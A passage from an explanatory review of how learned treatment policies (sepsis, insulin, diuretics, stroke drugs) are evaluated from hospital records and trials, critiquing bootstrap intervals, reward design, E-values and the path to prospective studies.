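Another approach is to ask a narrower question, such as when to start a single drug, but not how much to give. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* reviews a study of such a policy for vasopressin, with a cohort of 14,453 adults in septic shock who were already receiving noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor. The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 of them and used MIMIC-IV as one of three outside datasets. Because everyone in the cohort was already in shock, the estimate cannot improve by replacing patients in shock with those who never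 needed a vasopressor, as the zero-drug estimate did. But patients in shock still differ in severity, and doctors may start vasopressin because of something the records omit.

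## Other hospital and registry records

Researchers have also evaluated learned policies for conditions other than sepsis, mostly with WIS or FQE. The intervals around these estimates often cover less uncertainty than they seem to, because they depend on what the researchers resampled and whether they refitted their models each time.

### What the intervals cover

Four studies of different treatments bootstrapped their estimates. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their policies for treating low blood pressure in intensive care with fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. *Reinforcement learning evaluation of treatment policies for patients with hepatitis C virus* (Oselio, Singal and colleagues, 2022) compared rules for when 3,792 US veterans should start antiviral drugs. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues,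 2025) trained a policy that sets insulin doses every hour on the first day after heart surgery. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) learned a policy for when hospital patients who needed oxygen should get loop diuretics, which make the kidneys remove excess fluid.

The table shows the best policy from each study. The intervals are 90% for hepatitis C and 95% for insulin and diuretics.

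| Treatment | Estimator | Best policy | Current care | What the researchers resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | WIS | −0.30 ± 0.02 | −0.67 ± 0.04 | Test patients, 5 times |
| Hepatitis C (lower is better) | A form of WIS | 0.016 (0.016 to 0.019) | Not reported | Patients, 100 times |
| Insulin | FQE | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.06) | −1.29 (−1.37 to −1.20) | Test patients, 10,000 times |
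| Loop diuretics | WIS | 5.7% deaths (5.0% to 6.5%) | 6.2% deaths (5.6% to 6.8%) | Test hospital stays, 1,000 times |

None of the four papers describes refitting a model to the resamples. Each interval therefore holds the policy and fitted models fixed and measures only how much the estimate would vary with a different group of patients.

This matters most for the insulin policy. Desman and colleagues almost certainly resampled the predictions of one fitted model, because refitting would have meant training FQE 10,000 times for every policy. Their interval therefore leaves out that model's error. The clinicians' value is the average reward their patients received, so any optimism in the FQE model favours the policy. Running FQE on the clinicians' own policy and comparing the result with the recorded average could have revealed some of this optimism.

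The figures for low blood pressure are means and standard deviations over only five resamples, and a standard deviation calculated from five values is typically off by about a third. Zhang and colleagues had 3,914 test patients but report an effective sample size of 1,000 for current practice. Every patient has the same weight under the clinicians' own policy, so each resample probably contained 1,000 patients. The best policy's effective sample size of 705 is then about 70% of the resample, which is a high share, although capping the largest 5% of weights helped raise it.

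Their definition of a decision may also have favoured withholding treatment. They counted each unbroken period a patient spent in one decision region as a single decision, and labelled it with every treatment given during it. A patient whose blood pressure recovered within an hour had little time to receive anything, while one who stayed ill for six hours could receive both fluids and vasopressors. The "no treatment" decisions would therefore include many quick recoveries. Zhang and colleagues also read the progress notes of 50 patients whose doctors had disagreed with the policy. The notes gave plans, such as weaning the patient off vasopressors, but no reasons for particular choices.

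### Tuning a policy to its own test

Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and kept the one with the highest lower bound on 920 test patients, the same rule that selected the AI Clinician. The interval in the table comes from those same patients, so it is probably too high. In 649 patients from other US hospitals, who were not used to select the model, the policy's estimated advantage over clinicians was 0.39, compared with 1.29 in the first test. Selection and differences between hospitals could both have contributed to the drop, and separating their effects would require a third group of patients from the original hospital.

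The advantage also depends on how the reward scores glucose. An hour between 140 and 180 mg/dL scores 0.2, and the score falls to −1 at 70 and at 220. An hour at 100 therefore scores −0.49, although it is within the paper's range for appropriate control, 70 to 180. Below 180, the policy gives less insulin than clinicians did. Some of its estimated gain may come from letting glucose rise from about 100 to 140, which would not change the time patients spend in the 70 to 180 range.

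Desman and colleagues also asked two endocrinologists to recommend doses for 20 patients after seeing each patient's full record. The policy's doses were closer to these recommendations than the clinicians' doses were. In the original hospital, the average error was 0.9 units an hour for the policy and 2.0 for the clinicians; elsewhere, it was 1.9 and 2.2. This is evidence that the policy's doses are reasonable, but it does not measure how they would affect patients' glucose.

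The hepatitis C study tied the policy even more closely to the score used to evaluate it. Oselio and colleagues used a published model's estimate of each patient's risk of cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) within a year, summed over visits with a discount, as the outcome instead of recorded cases. The best of their four rules makes treatment likely once the same model puts the risk above 0.3%. They chose that threshold with a grid search for the lowest total risk, in effect tuning the rule to the score they then reported. The other rules, which used blood tests and logistic regressions, scored between 0.023 and 0.028.

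The choice of patients also made treatment look better than it was. Oselio and colleagues excluded 397 patients whom the drugs did not cure and 138 who needed more than one course, so every treated patient in the analysis was cured. It did help the evaluation that a course of antivirals is fixed once it starts, because the importance weights only have to cover the decisions up to that point.

If 0.016 is the estimate from the full cohort, it lies at the bottom of its interval, so nearly all the resamples gave a higher risk. A pivot interval would run from 0.013 to 0.016. Two standard methods applied to the same resamples thus give intervals that barely overlap, so neither is reliable. The paper also gives no value for the care that the veterans actually received, so it cannot show that the rule would have improved on that care.

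### Deferring to clinicians: the PROP-RL pipeline

Lee and colleagues kept their test patients apart from all the choices made during training. Their pipeline, PROP-RL, used 36,570 hospital stays at one Michigan centre and worked as follows:

1. Split the stays from 2015 to 2018 into training and validation parts in ten different ways.
2. Use each split to build several candidate definitions of a patient's state, with 20 to 160 groups of similar patients.
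3. Estimate the clinicians' behaviour as the share of patients in each state who received a diuretic that day.
4. Train policies that avoid treatments clinicians rarely chose, and pick the settings that do best across the ten splits. In states where the choice makes little difference to the outcome, let the policy follow the clinicians.
5. Retrain on all the stays from 2015 to 2018, and evaluate the result with WIS on 6,805 stays from 2019.

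The final policy had 60 states. It deferred to clinicians in 36, recommended their more common choice in 22 and departed from it in two. Because it stayed close to clinicians' practice, its effective sample size was 3,168, or 47% of the test stays. Without the deferral step, no policy had an effective sample size that reached 10% of the validation set.

The estimated reduction in mortality was 0.52 percentage points, with a two-sided 95% interval from −0.03 to 1.05, which includes zero. The p-value of 0.03 that Lee and colleagues report comes from a one-sided test.

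The abstract instead emphasises the 2,152 stays that passed through one of the two states where the policy departed from usual practice. Estimated mortality for these stays fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, a reduction of 1.6 points (interval 0.4 to 2.8). That is about 34 fewer deaths, compared with about 35 fewer for the whole test set, so nearly all the estimated benefit comes from these stays.

In both states the policy always gives a diuretic, while clinicians did so about a third of the time. Patients in these states were older than average and had mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest may explain the clinicians' hesitation. If clinicians withheld the drug from the frailest of these patients for reasons missing from the records, those who received it would have done better even without it. Earlier treatment could also affect whether a patient reached one of the two states, which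 makes the subgroup harder to interpret.

Lee and colleagues estimated mortality under the clinicians' policy at 6.2%. This had to equal the recorded mortality, because the effective sample size was all 6,805 stays and every stay therefore had the same weight. They took the match as a sign that their states captured clinicians' behaviour, but this check could not have failed.

Their test of the pipeline's components is more useful, because it shows variation that the bootstrap interval leaves out. When they used only one data split and one definition of the states, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, above the clinicians' 6.2%. The complete pipeline's "worst case" was 5.7%, but the complete pipeline appears to produce only one policy, so the comparison somewhat favors it.

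### When four estimators agree

Researchers often present agreement among estimators as a sign that a result is sound. In *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) learned a policy for dosing propofol and ketamine from 614 episodes of care in burn patients aged 65 or over. They scored it against a policy that imitates clinicians, and set the value of the imitation policy at 1.

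| Estimator | Learned policy | Same method without safety limits |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 1.289 | 1.214 |
| WIS | 1.274 | 1.198 |
| Doubly robust | 1.261 | 1.187 |
| FQE | 1.243 | 1.176 |

Yuan and colleagues argue that the four estimators make different assumptions, so their agreement reflects "genuine policy superiority". (Their text says that the policy without safety limits had the higher importance sampling score, but their table shows the reverse.)

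Agreement between estimators does rule out some errors. Similar results from importance sampling and WIS suggest that the average weight is close to 1. FQE relies on an outcome model and WIS on propensities, so a large error in just one of those models would usually make their estimates differ. Comparing estimators cannot reveal an error they share. In the hidden-severity example, the direct method, IPS and the doubly robust estimator all gave exactly 0.82 for a policy whose true value was 0.70.

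Several sources of error could affect all four estimates in the burn study. Patients who received ketamine had less inflammation to begin with, and fewer of them died (6.9% against 12.1%). If anaesthetists chose ketamine for patients they judged to be more stable, every estimate could overstate the drug's benefit. The reward also includes a forecast of an inflammatory marker from the team's own model, so any error in the forecast affects every estimate. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded confounders, such as the surgeon's preferences, could remain.

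The estimates are reported without intervals or effective sample sizes. An operation can involve dozens of dose adjustments, and with 614 episodes the importance weights should vary a great deal, so estimates this close together need an explanation. The p-values below 0.001 for better blood pressure come from running the policies in a fitted model of the patients. They measure how consistently the simulated results differ, and they apply to real patients only if the model is accurate.

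### When the reward contains the prognosis

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Kihun Rhee examined a policy's apparent gain and found that it did not hold up. The estimators disagreed widely. Rhee used registry records of 44,894 stroke patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals after national guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chooses among six combinations of anti-clotting drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The outcome is the modified Rankin score at three months, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The reward is minus the score divided by 6, with a further penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery.

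With this reward, FQE estimated that the policy improved on the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for deterioration in the first 72 hours raised the estimated gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point on the Rankin scale corresponds to a reward of 0.167, so the larger gain is about a sixteenth of a point.

Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival, and that confounding by severity had produced the gain. To test this, Rhee trained a model to predict the Rankin score from 743 features that excluded the treatments, and rewarded only the difference from the prediction:

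r = −(Rankin score − predicted score) / 6

A patient with a mild stroke who scored 1, as expected, now gets 0 instead of −0.07 (−0.17 plus the bonus of 0.1). A patient with a severe stroke who was expected to score 4 but scored 3 gets +0.17 instead of −0.5. With this reward, the gain fell to 0.0033 (p = 0.132). When Rhee adjusted the deterioration penalty in the same way, the gain was 0.0025 (p = 0.291). For Rankin scores after one year in 35,744 patients, the gain similarly fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

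Rhee's explanation, "reward-embedded confounding", is incomplete. The predicted score depends only on a patient's baseline features, and both policies are meant to treat the same patients, so subtracting it from the actual score raises both policy values by the same average amount and leaves the true difference between them unchanged. An estimator that fully adjusted for severity would report the same gain with or without the subtraction. Part of the drop may therefore come from FQE adjusting poorly for severity, perhaps because its state contained only 421 features. The new reward also dropped the separate terms for death and good recovery, and the policy trained on it was apparently different, since its effective sample size differed.

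When Rhee adjusted the final outcome but not the deterioration penalty, the estimated gain fell to −0.0065, with an interval entirely below zero. The paper attributes 218.6% of the change to confounding in the final outcome because this adjustment removed 0.0167, while the net change was only 0.0076. The estimate can be significantly positive, significantly negative or close to zero depending on how the analyst defines the reward, so it is too fragile to support a change in treatment.

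The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit. The prediction model learned from treated patients, so if most patients of a given type received a helpful drug, their predicted scores already include its benefit. Rhee estimated the loss for statins, which 90% of patients received. In simulated outcomes with a known treatment effect, the adjustment removed 24% to 26% of that effect, and a theoretical calculation gave 27%. Correcting the gain of 0.0033 for a 27% loss gives 0.0045, or less than 3% of a Rankin point. The calculation assumes that statins help everyone equally. Rhee estimated that the study could reliably detect only gains of about 0.006 or more, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

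Two further analyses supported the conclusion of little or no gain. In a model comparing patients with and without statins, the adjustment also cut the estimated benefit by 75%, but this is not independent evidence because the model used the same adjusted outcome. An analysis of recurrent strokes used a different outcome and found no significant reduction in ischaemic strokes for any treatment. It also linked anticoagulants to more recurrent strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Rhee attributes this link to doctors giving these drugs to sicker patients, so some confounding probably remained.

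### Why the stroke estimators disagreed

Importance weighting was not a useful check. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the cohort, even though each patient had only two decisions. Doctors prescribed anticoagulants without a statin to 2.5% of patients, and the policy recommended this much more often. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴, so the product of that patient's two estimated propensities was about 10⁻¹⁵ or less. A registry of this size cannot support a probability that small, so errors in the propensity model probably also contributed to the problem.

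A doubly robust estimate with weights capped at 10 differed from FQE by 0.055, eight times the gain of 0.0069. After the reward adjustment the difference was 0.007, which met Rhee's criterion of 0.02 but was still twice the estimated gain. Rhee calls FQE the "least problematic" method for these data, but FQE has to extrapolate for treatments that doctors rarely gave. Weighting failed because the policy chose those treatments.

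The learning algorithm's own predictions, called direct Q-values, were much worse. In about 450 training runs, they were between 5 and 131 times the FQE estimate. The algorithm chooses the treatment with the highest predicted value, so it favours treatments it overrates, and the direct Q-value is that same prediction. FQE instead fits a new model to a policy that is already fixed. The gap is consistent with the simulated sepsis rankings, where the algorithm's own predictions did worst, but the true value for the stroke patients is unknown.

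Unlike the four bootstrap studies, Rhee repeated the training with 15 combinations of data split and random seed and calculated intervals from the 15 results. These intervals include the variation from training, but they treat the results as independent although the training sets overlap heavily. Rhee cites a standard correction for this but increases the standard error by only 12%. In its usual form, the correction for 15 results, with a fifth of the data held out each time, would more than double the standard error. The p-values would then rise from 0.0002 to about 0.04 and from 0.048 to about 0.3, so the evidence for a gain was weak even before Rhee adjusted the reward.

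### Why an E-value of 18 gave no protection

An E-value measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away an association between a treatment and an outcome. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If treated patients recover twice as often as others, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. This means a hidden cause could explain the whole association only if it had a risk ratio of at least 3.4 with both treatment and recovery, after adjusting for the recorded features.

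The gain of 0.0101 disappeared when Rhee adjusted for severity, which was in the records, even though Rhee had calculated an E-value of 18.37 for it. An E-value that high would normally suggest that hidden confounding was a very unlikely explanation. But E-values concern causes that the records omit, so even a very high one can't show whether the reward or estimator handles a recorded cause badly.

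The E-value of 18.37 is also a misleading measure of robustness to hidden confounding. Policy values have no natural risk ratio, so Rhee used exp(gain / standard error), which gives a risk ratio of 9.4 for a gain of a sixteenth of a Rankin point. This ratio mostly reflects the precision of the estimate, so the same gain has an E-value of 18, 36 or 302 depending on whether the 15 results are counted as 3, 5 or 15 independent ones. Rhee describes these values as approximate upper bounds. The usual conversion for a continuous outcome is exp(0.91 × d), where d is the effect size in standard deviations, here about 0.04. This gives an E-value of only about 1.2, so a weak hidden confounder could explain the gain.

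### A six-step checklist

Rhee turned this experience into a checklist for evaluating a learned policy:

1. Report an FQE estimate, and do not rely on direct Q-values alone if they are at least twice as large.
2. Use importance weights only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the cohort.
3. Calculate an E-value for hidden causes, as a necessary but insufficient check.
4. Remove baseline prognosis from the reward and see whether the gain survives.
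5. Compare the result with methods that do not use reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether findings about subgroups are stable.

With the adjusted reward, the policy's estimated gain across the 20 hospitals was almost uncorrelated with how much doctors agreed with it (−0.03). With the unadjusted reward, the correlation was −0.50 (p = 0.027), which could have suggested that the policy would help most at hospitals where doctors agreed with it least.

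Rhee applied the checklist to three prominent papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, and found that none reported FQE or any of steps 4 to 6. The policies for diuretics and low blood pressure easily pass the second step, while the papers on insulin, burns and hepatitis C report no effective sample size for their policies. Rhee acknowledges that the checklist comes from one registry and that nobody has validated it elsewhere. The checklist also does not cover two problems that affected the insulin estimate: choosing the policy on the test patients and calculating an interval without refitting the model.

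## Prospective studies and randomised trials

None of the policies in the retrospective studies had guided a patient's care. Zhao puts prospective studies on the fifth rung of an "evidence ladder", in which each rung depends on the ones below it.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Review by the people affected, with reasons for the choice of states, treatments and rewards |
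| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks of overlap, confounding, missing data and timing |
| Estimation | Would the policy improve average outcomes? | Several off-policy estimators, intervals and simple baselines |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Subgroups, sensitivity analyses and worst cases |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in daily practice? | Silent trials, micro-randomised trials and controlled rollout |
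| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Monitoring, repeated audits and a response to drift |

The bootstrap is used at the estimation stage, and adversarial methods are used mostly for stress testing. Zhao argues that systems should need more evidence when their actions are more immediate and irreversible, so a device that adjusts an infusion needs more than a tool that suggests hypotheses.

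A system can do well in earlier stages of evaluation and still fail in use. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on retrospective data and then worsened outcomes in practice.

### The AI Clinician on its way to the bedside

The AI Clinician's developers began with a safety analysis, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards, then counted how often clinicians in MIMIC-III had made the corresponding mistake when each situation arose. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid a patient has.

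| Hazard | Situation | Times it arose | Clinicians made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Mean blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean blood pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid dose | Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | 9,409 | 37% |

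The AI Clinician chose the hazardous option less often than clinicians in three of the four situations. In the third, the difference was not statistically significant. Festor, Jia and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous choices, the original system made 20,079 and the retrained system made 18,929.

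Some of these choices may have been reasonable. Clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, mostly in patients who were less ill by other measures. Festor, Jia and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have tolerated it deliberately. The penalty is also a weak safeguard. Zhao warns against expressing firm clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because an algorithm can accept the penalty in exchange for gains elsewhere. The retrained system still made a hazardous choice at 1.9% of decision points, and a rule blocking those doses would have reduced this to zero.

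Off-policy evaluation valued the original policy at 99.5, the retrained one at 90 and the clinicians' at 0. Festor, Jia and colleagues conclude that the safety constraints reduced performance only slightly. But if the reward still ran from −100 for death to 100 for survival, a value of 99.5 means that almost nobody would die, and a value of 0 means that half the patients died under their doctors' care. Only about 22% died in the data used to develop the original system, so these values are too implausible to show how much the constraints reduced performance.

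The next step was a "shadow mode" study, in which researchers showed the system's output to off-duty intensive-care doctors, using batches of pseudonymised patient data. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, a trial registry entry, lists the study's aims as building software that connects to live hospital records and checking the system's safety on current UK patients. Because patients receive their usual care throughout, shadow mode can reveal missing data or alarming doses without putting anyone at risk, but it cannot show how patients would fare on the recommended doses.

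The registry entry describes a bedside study in four intensive-care units across two hospital trusts. The system would run in real time on dedicated computers, and senior doctors would evaluate it. Nagendran and colleagues called the system's prospective evaluation "ongoing" in 2023, but in February 2026 the registry still listed the bedside study as "not yet enrolling", with no results.

The planned enrolment is 64 patients, with no comparison group, and the aim is to test feasibility before a large randomised trial. About 19% of UK sepsis patients die, according to the registry entry, so a death rate measured in 64 patients would have a standard error of about five percentage points. With that much error, the study could not reliably detect even a substantial effect on survival. By excluding patients whose care has limits, such as a decision not to use vasopressors, the study avoids one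 problem with the retrospective work.

### Why advice is a different policy

An off-policy estimate assumes that every patient receives the treatment the policy chooses. At the bedside, clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore the recommendation, and Zhao calls the result a joint human–AI policy. In the simplest case, clinicians accept the advice for a patient with features x with probability c(x) and otherwise treat as they always did. Patients then receive

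μ(a | x) = c(x) π(a | x) + [1 − c(x)] b(a | x)

If clinicians accepted 60% of the advice at random, a single-decision policy would deliver 60% of its estimated benefit. But acceptance is unlikely to be random. Suppose a policy recommends a change of treatment for 100 patients, and the change raises the chance of survival by 10 points for half of them and lowers it by 10 points for the others. Nothing in the records separates the two groups. The policy's true benefit is zero if clinicians always follow it. If they can see at the bedside which patients the change would harm, and reject the advice only for them, the policy saves five lives. If they accept the advice only for the patients it harms, five more patients die.

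The same estimate could therefore come from a helpful system or a harmful one. Records made before the advice existed contain no data on c(x), so researchers have to measure it with clinicians.

### How doctors respond to unsafe advice

Nagendran and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 patient cases each on a computer and asked them to prescribe fluid and vasopressor doses. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with an explanation. The AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL an hour from what doctors prescribed without advice. Adding an explanation did not make the advice more persuasive, as the average shift was 85 mL an hour. Doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed its suggestions.

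In a more realistic experiment, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues had 38 doctors each work through six sepsis cases in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers wrote the AI's advice themselves, and in two of the six cases it was an extreme overdose or underdose. Doctors prescribed before and after seeing the advice, then said whether they would stop a machine from carrying it out.

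Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion, many of whom had wanted one before seeing any recommendation. The nurse's scripted attempts to talk doctors out of their decisions succeeded only 5% of the time.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe. At these rates, doctors would stop 83 unsafe recommendations and let 17 through, but they would also stop 261 safe ones. Most of the advice they rejected would be safe, and rejecting it could remove much of the policy's benefit.

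Real errors may be harder to catch than those in the study, because the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet evaluated the system prospectively. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of a skin problem in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice.

Explanations did not seem to help doctors recognise unsafe advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the gaze of 19 of these doctors. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704), but did not clearly look more at the explanations beside it. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest difference.

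### Insulin doses for 16 patients

Diabetes researchers have treated patients according to a learned policy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a system on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. One part predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin. The other learns to choose doses by interacting with those predictions. It also learns to imitate doctors, which keeps its doses within a reasonable range.

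For 40 past patients, the system's doses differed from those of an expert panel by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. Endocrinologists later judged its recommendations at the bedsides of 20 patients. Finally, 16 patients received five days of treatment guided by the system, and their doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations.

Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last. The share of time in the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 rose from 61% to 86%, and time below the range barely changed. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose).

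The trial shows that doctors were willing to use the system and that it caused no obvious harm in this small group. None of the 16 patients had a severe episode, but the true rate could still be as high as 17%. The trial had no control group, so it cannot show that the system lowered glucose more than doctors would have. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, and regular meals and daily attention from specialists would probably have lowered it anyway.

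The trial did not test off-policy evaluation either. Wang, Liu and colleagues had used WIS to show that their policy scored higher than other methods, but the trial had no usual-care group, so it measured no advantage to compare with that estimate. They call for a large randomised trial at several hospitals.

A search of open-access papers on PubMed since mid-2024 found no randomised trial of a treatment policy learned from records, although one may have been published elsewhere. Recent work has mostly remained retrospective, and Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) conclude the same about learned fluid policies in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* calls for prospective validation of its policy before routine use, and *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician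 harnesses artificial intelligence* warns that doctors should not yet use its system to make decisions for new patients.

### When records and trials answer the same question

Without trials of learned policies, the best available way to check record-based estimates is to compare them with trial results on simpler questions. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, which tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using US insurance claims. For each trial, the researchers applied its entry criteria to the claims data, matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered a protocol before comparing outcomes.

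| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 closely emulated | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the effects | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

Adjustment often removed much of the confounding. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.87, meaning the drug lowered the rate of cardiovascular events by 13%. In claims data, the hazard ratio was 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after.

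Agreement was worse when the claims data could not reproduce the trial's design. Three trials started antiplatelet drugs in hospital, but insurance claims do not record drugs given there. The researchers had to begin follow-up at the first prescription after discharge, which left out early deaths and moved the estimates towards no effect. IMPACT, a trial in chronic lung disease, required patients to stop their maintenance drugs on entry, which rarely happens in ordinary care. Its hazard ratio was 0.85, while the database estimate was 1.13, a significant effect in the opposite direction.

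The split between close and other emulations calls for some caution because the researchers defined it after the fact. The overall correlation was also sensitive to individual trials, and removing one or two outliers gave values from 0.44 to 0.86.

For two trials, the researchers registered their protocols and produced estimates before the trial results were public. Both estimates agreed with the trials on all three yes-or-no measures, but neither trial was a demanding test. One found a hazard ratio of 0.98, close to no effect. The other had an interval from 0.59 to 2.79, which is so wide that almost any estimate would have agreed with it.

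*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 comparisons of emulations with trials, drawn from 49 studies. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 close emulations. The review states that every emulation came after its trial was published, although it draws on RCT-DUPLICATE, which made two advance predictions. Researchers who know a trial's result may, even unintentionally, choose the analysis that reproduces it. The review also cites Hemkens and colleagues, who found that 16 observational studies published before the corresponding trials markedly overestimated the treatments' effects on mortality.

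Agreement on these questions is encouraging for evaluating a choice between two drugs when the records include the main reasons for the choice. It is weaker evidence that policies can be evaluated reliably in intensive care, where doctors adjust treatment every few hours in response to things they may not record. Only two of the 106 comparisons concerned intensive care.

### What the CLOVERS trial says about fluids and vasopressors

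The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. CLOVERS, a trial published in 2023, tested a similar shift in 1,563 patients with low blood pressure from sepsis. According to *Molecular Phenotyping of Patients with Sepsis and Kidney Injury*, doctors in the restrictive group used vasopressors first and gave fluids only as rescue treatment. In the liberal group, they gave fluids first, starting with a recommended 2 litres, and kept vasopressors for rescue. Both strategies lasted 24 hours.

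*Fluids in sepsis* reports that the restrictive group received about 2.1 litres less fluid than the liberal group, and that 14.0% of its patients died before discharge home by day 90, compared with 14.9% of the liberal group. *Advances in resuscitation and deresuscitation* gives a p-value of 0.61 for the difference in deaths. Nguyen and colleagues report that the trial stopped early for futility and that earlier vasopressor use required more intensive-care resources.

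If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 4.4 percentage points fewer deaths to 2.6 more. CLOVERS makes a large average benefit from favouring vasopressors unlikely, but it cannot rule out a benefit of one or two points. Given this result, the AI Clinician's retrospective estimate, which implied that better dosing would prevent almost every death, looks even less credible.

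CLOVERS compared two strategies that applied to everyone, so it did not test the AI Clinician, which varies its doses with the patient's condition. A strategy with no average effect could still help some patients and harm others. *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease* found that among 196 such patients in CLOVERS, 21.7% of the restrictive group died, compared with 39.4% of the liberal group. By subtraction, about 13% of the other patients died on the restrictive strategy and 11% on the liberal one. Researchers chose this subgroup after the trial, so the contrast may be partly due to chance.

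Three years before CLOVERS reported, Shahn, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) published *Fluid-limiting treatment strategies among sepsis patients in the ICU*, which they hoped would help interpret the trial. They used the records of 1,639 MIMIC-III patients to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed usual practice but stopped all fluids at a fixed cap during the first 24 hours. Using inverse propensity weights and 500 bootstrap samples, they found that an 8-litre cap lowered estimated mortality by 1.0 percentage point (interval 0.3 to 1.6).

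This is similar to the 0.9-point difference in CLOVERS, but CLOVERS changed early treatment much more broadly than the cap would have. Only 159 of the 1,639 patients, about a tenth, had received 8 litres or more and would have been treated differently under the cap. To lower overall mortality by one point, the cap would have had to prevent about 16 deaths among those 159, which is a large effect for a limit on fluids.

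Shahn and colleagues point out that a cap issued as a guideline would also differ from the policy they evaluated. Doctors who knew the limit in advance might start vasopressors earlier or give less fluid from the beginning.

### Trials that record the treatment probabilities

Off-policy evaluation can also use trial data, and the weights are then exact because the researchers set the propensities. In CLOVERS each patient had about a 50% chance of either strategy. For the rule "restrictive for patients with advanced kidney disease, liberal for everyone else", patients whose assigned strategy matches the rule have a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of zero. The SNIPS estimate is therefore the death rate among the matching patients. About 95 of these 769 patients died, or 12.4% (95% interval 10.0% to 14.7%).

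Hidden causes could not have influenced which strategy each patient received, and overlap holds for every patient. The estimate is still too optimistic because the rule was derived from and evaluated on the same patients. Even so, its interval includes 14.0%, the mortality when everyone was assigned the restrictive strategy.

A micro-randomised trial applies the same idea to repeated decisions. Suppose a phone app decides five times a day whether to remind someone to take a walk, and sends the reminder with probability 0.6. Researchers want to evaluate a policy that reminds only people who have been sitting for the past hour. A seated person who got a reminder has a weight of 1/0.6, or 1.67, and an active person who got none has a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5. If the app changes its probabilities as it learns, it only has to store the probability it used for each decision.

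The weights still multiply across decisions when the propensities are known. A week contains 35 of these decisions, and a person who was always seated would have less than a 1 in 50 million chance of matching the policy at every one. Researchers therefore usually measure an outcome soon after each decision, such as steps in the next half hour. Zhao cautions that improvements in such short-term measures may not lead to better health, and that people can grow used to repeated messages. Rapid randomisation would also be unethical for many high-risk treatments.

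In a hospital, researchers could instead randomise whether doctors see a system's advice, while leaving the choice of treatment to them. The researchers then know the probability that the advice is shown, but not the probability of each treatment. The difference in outcomes between the groups measures the effect of the joint policy of doctor and system, including overrides, compared with doctors alone. Doctors might apply what they learn from the advice to patients in the comparison group, so it may be safer to randomise whole wards or periods of time.
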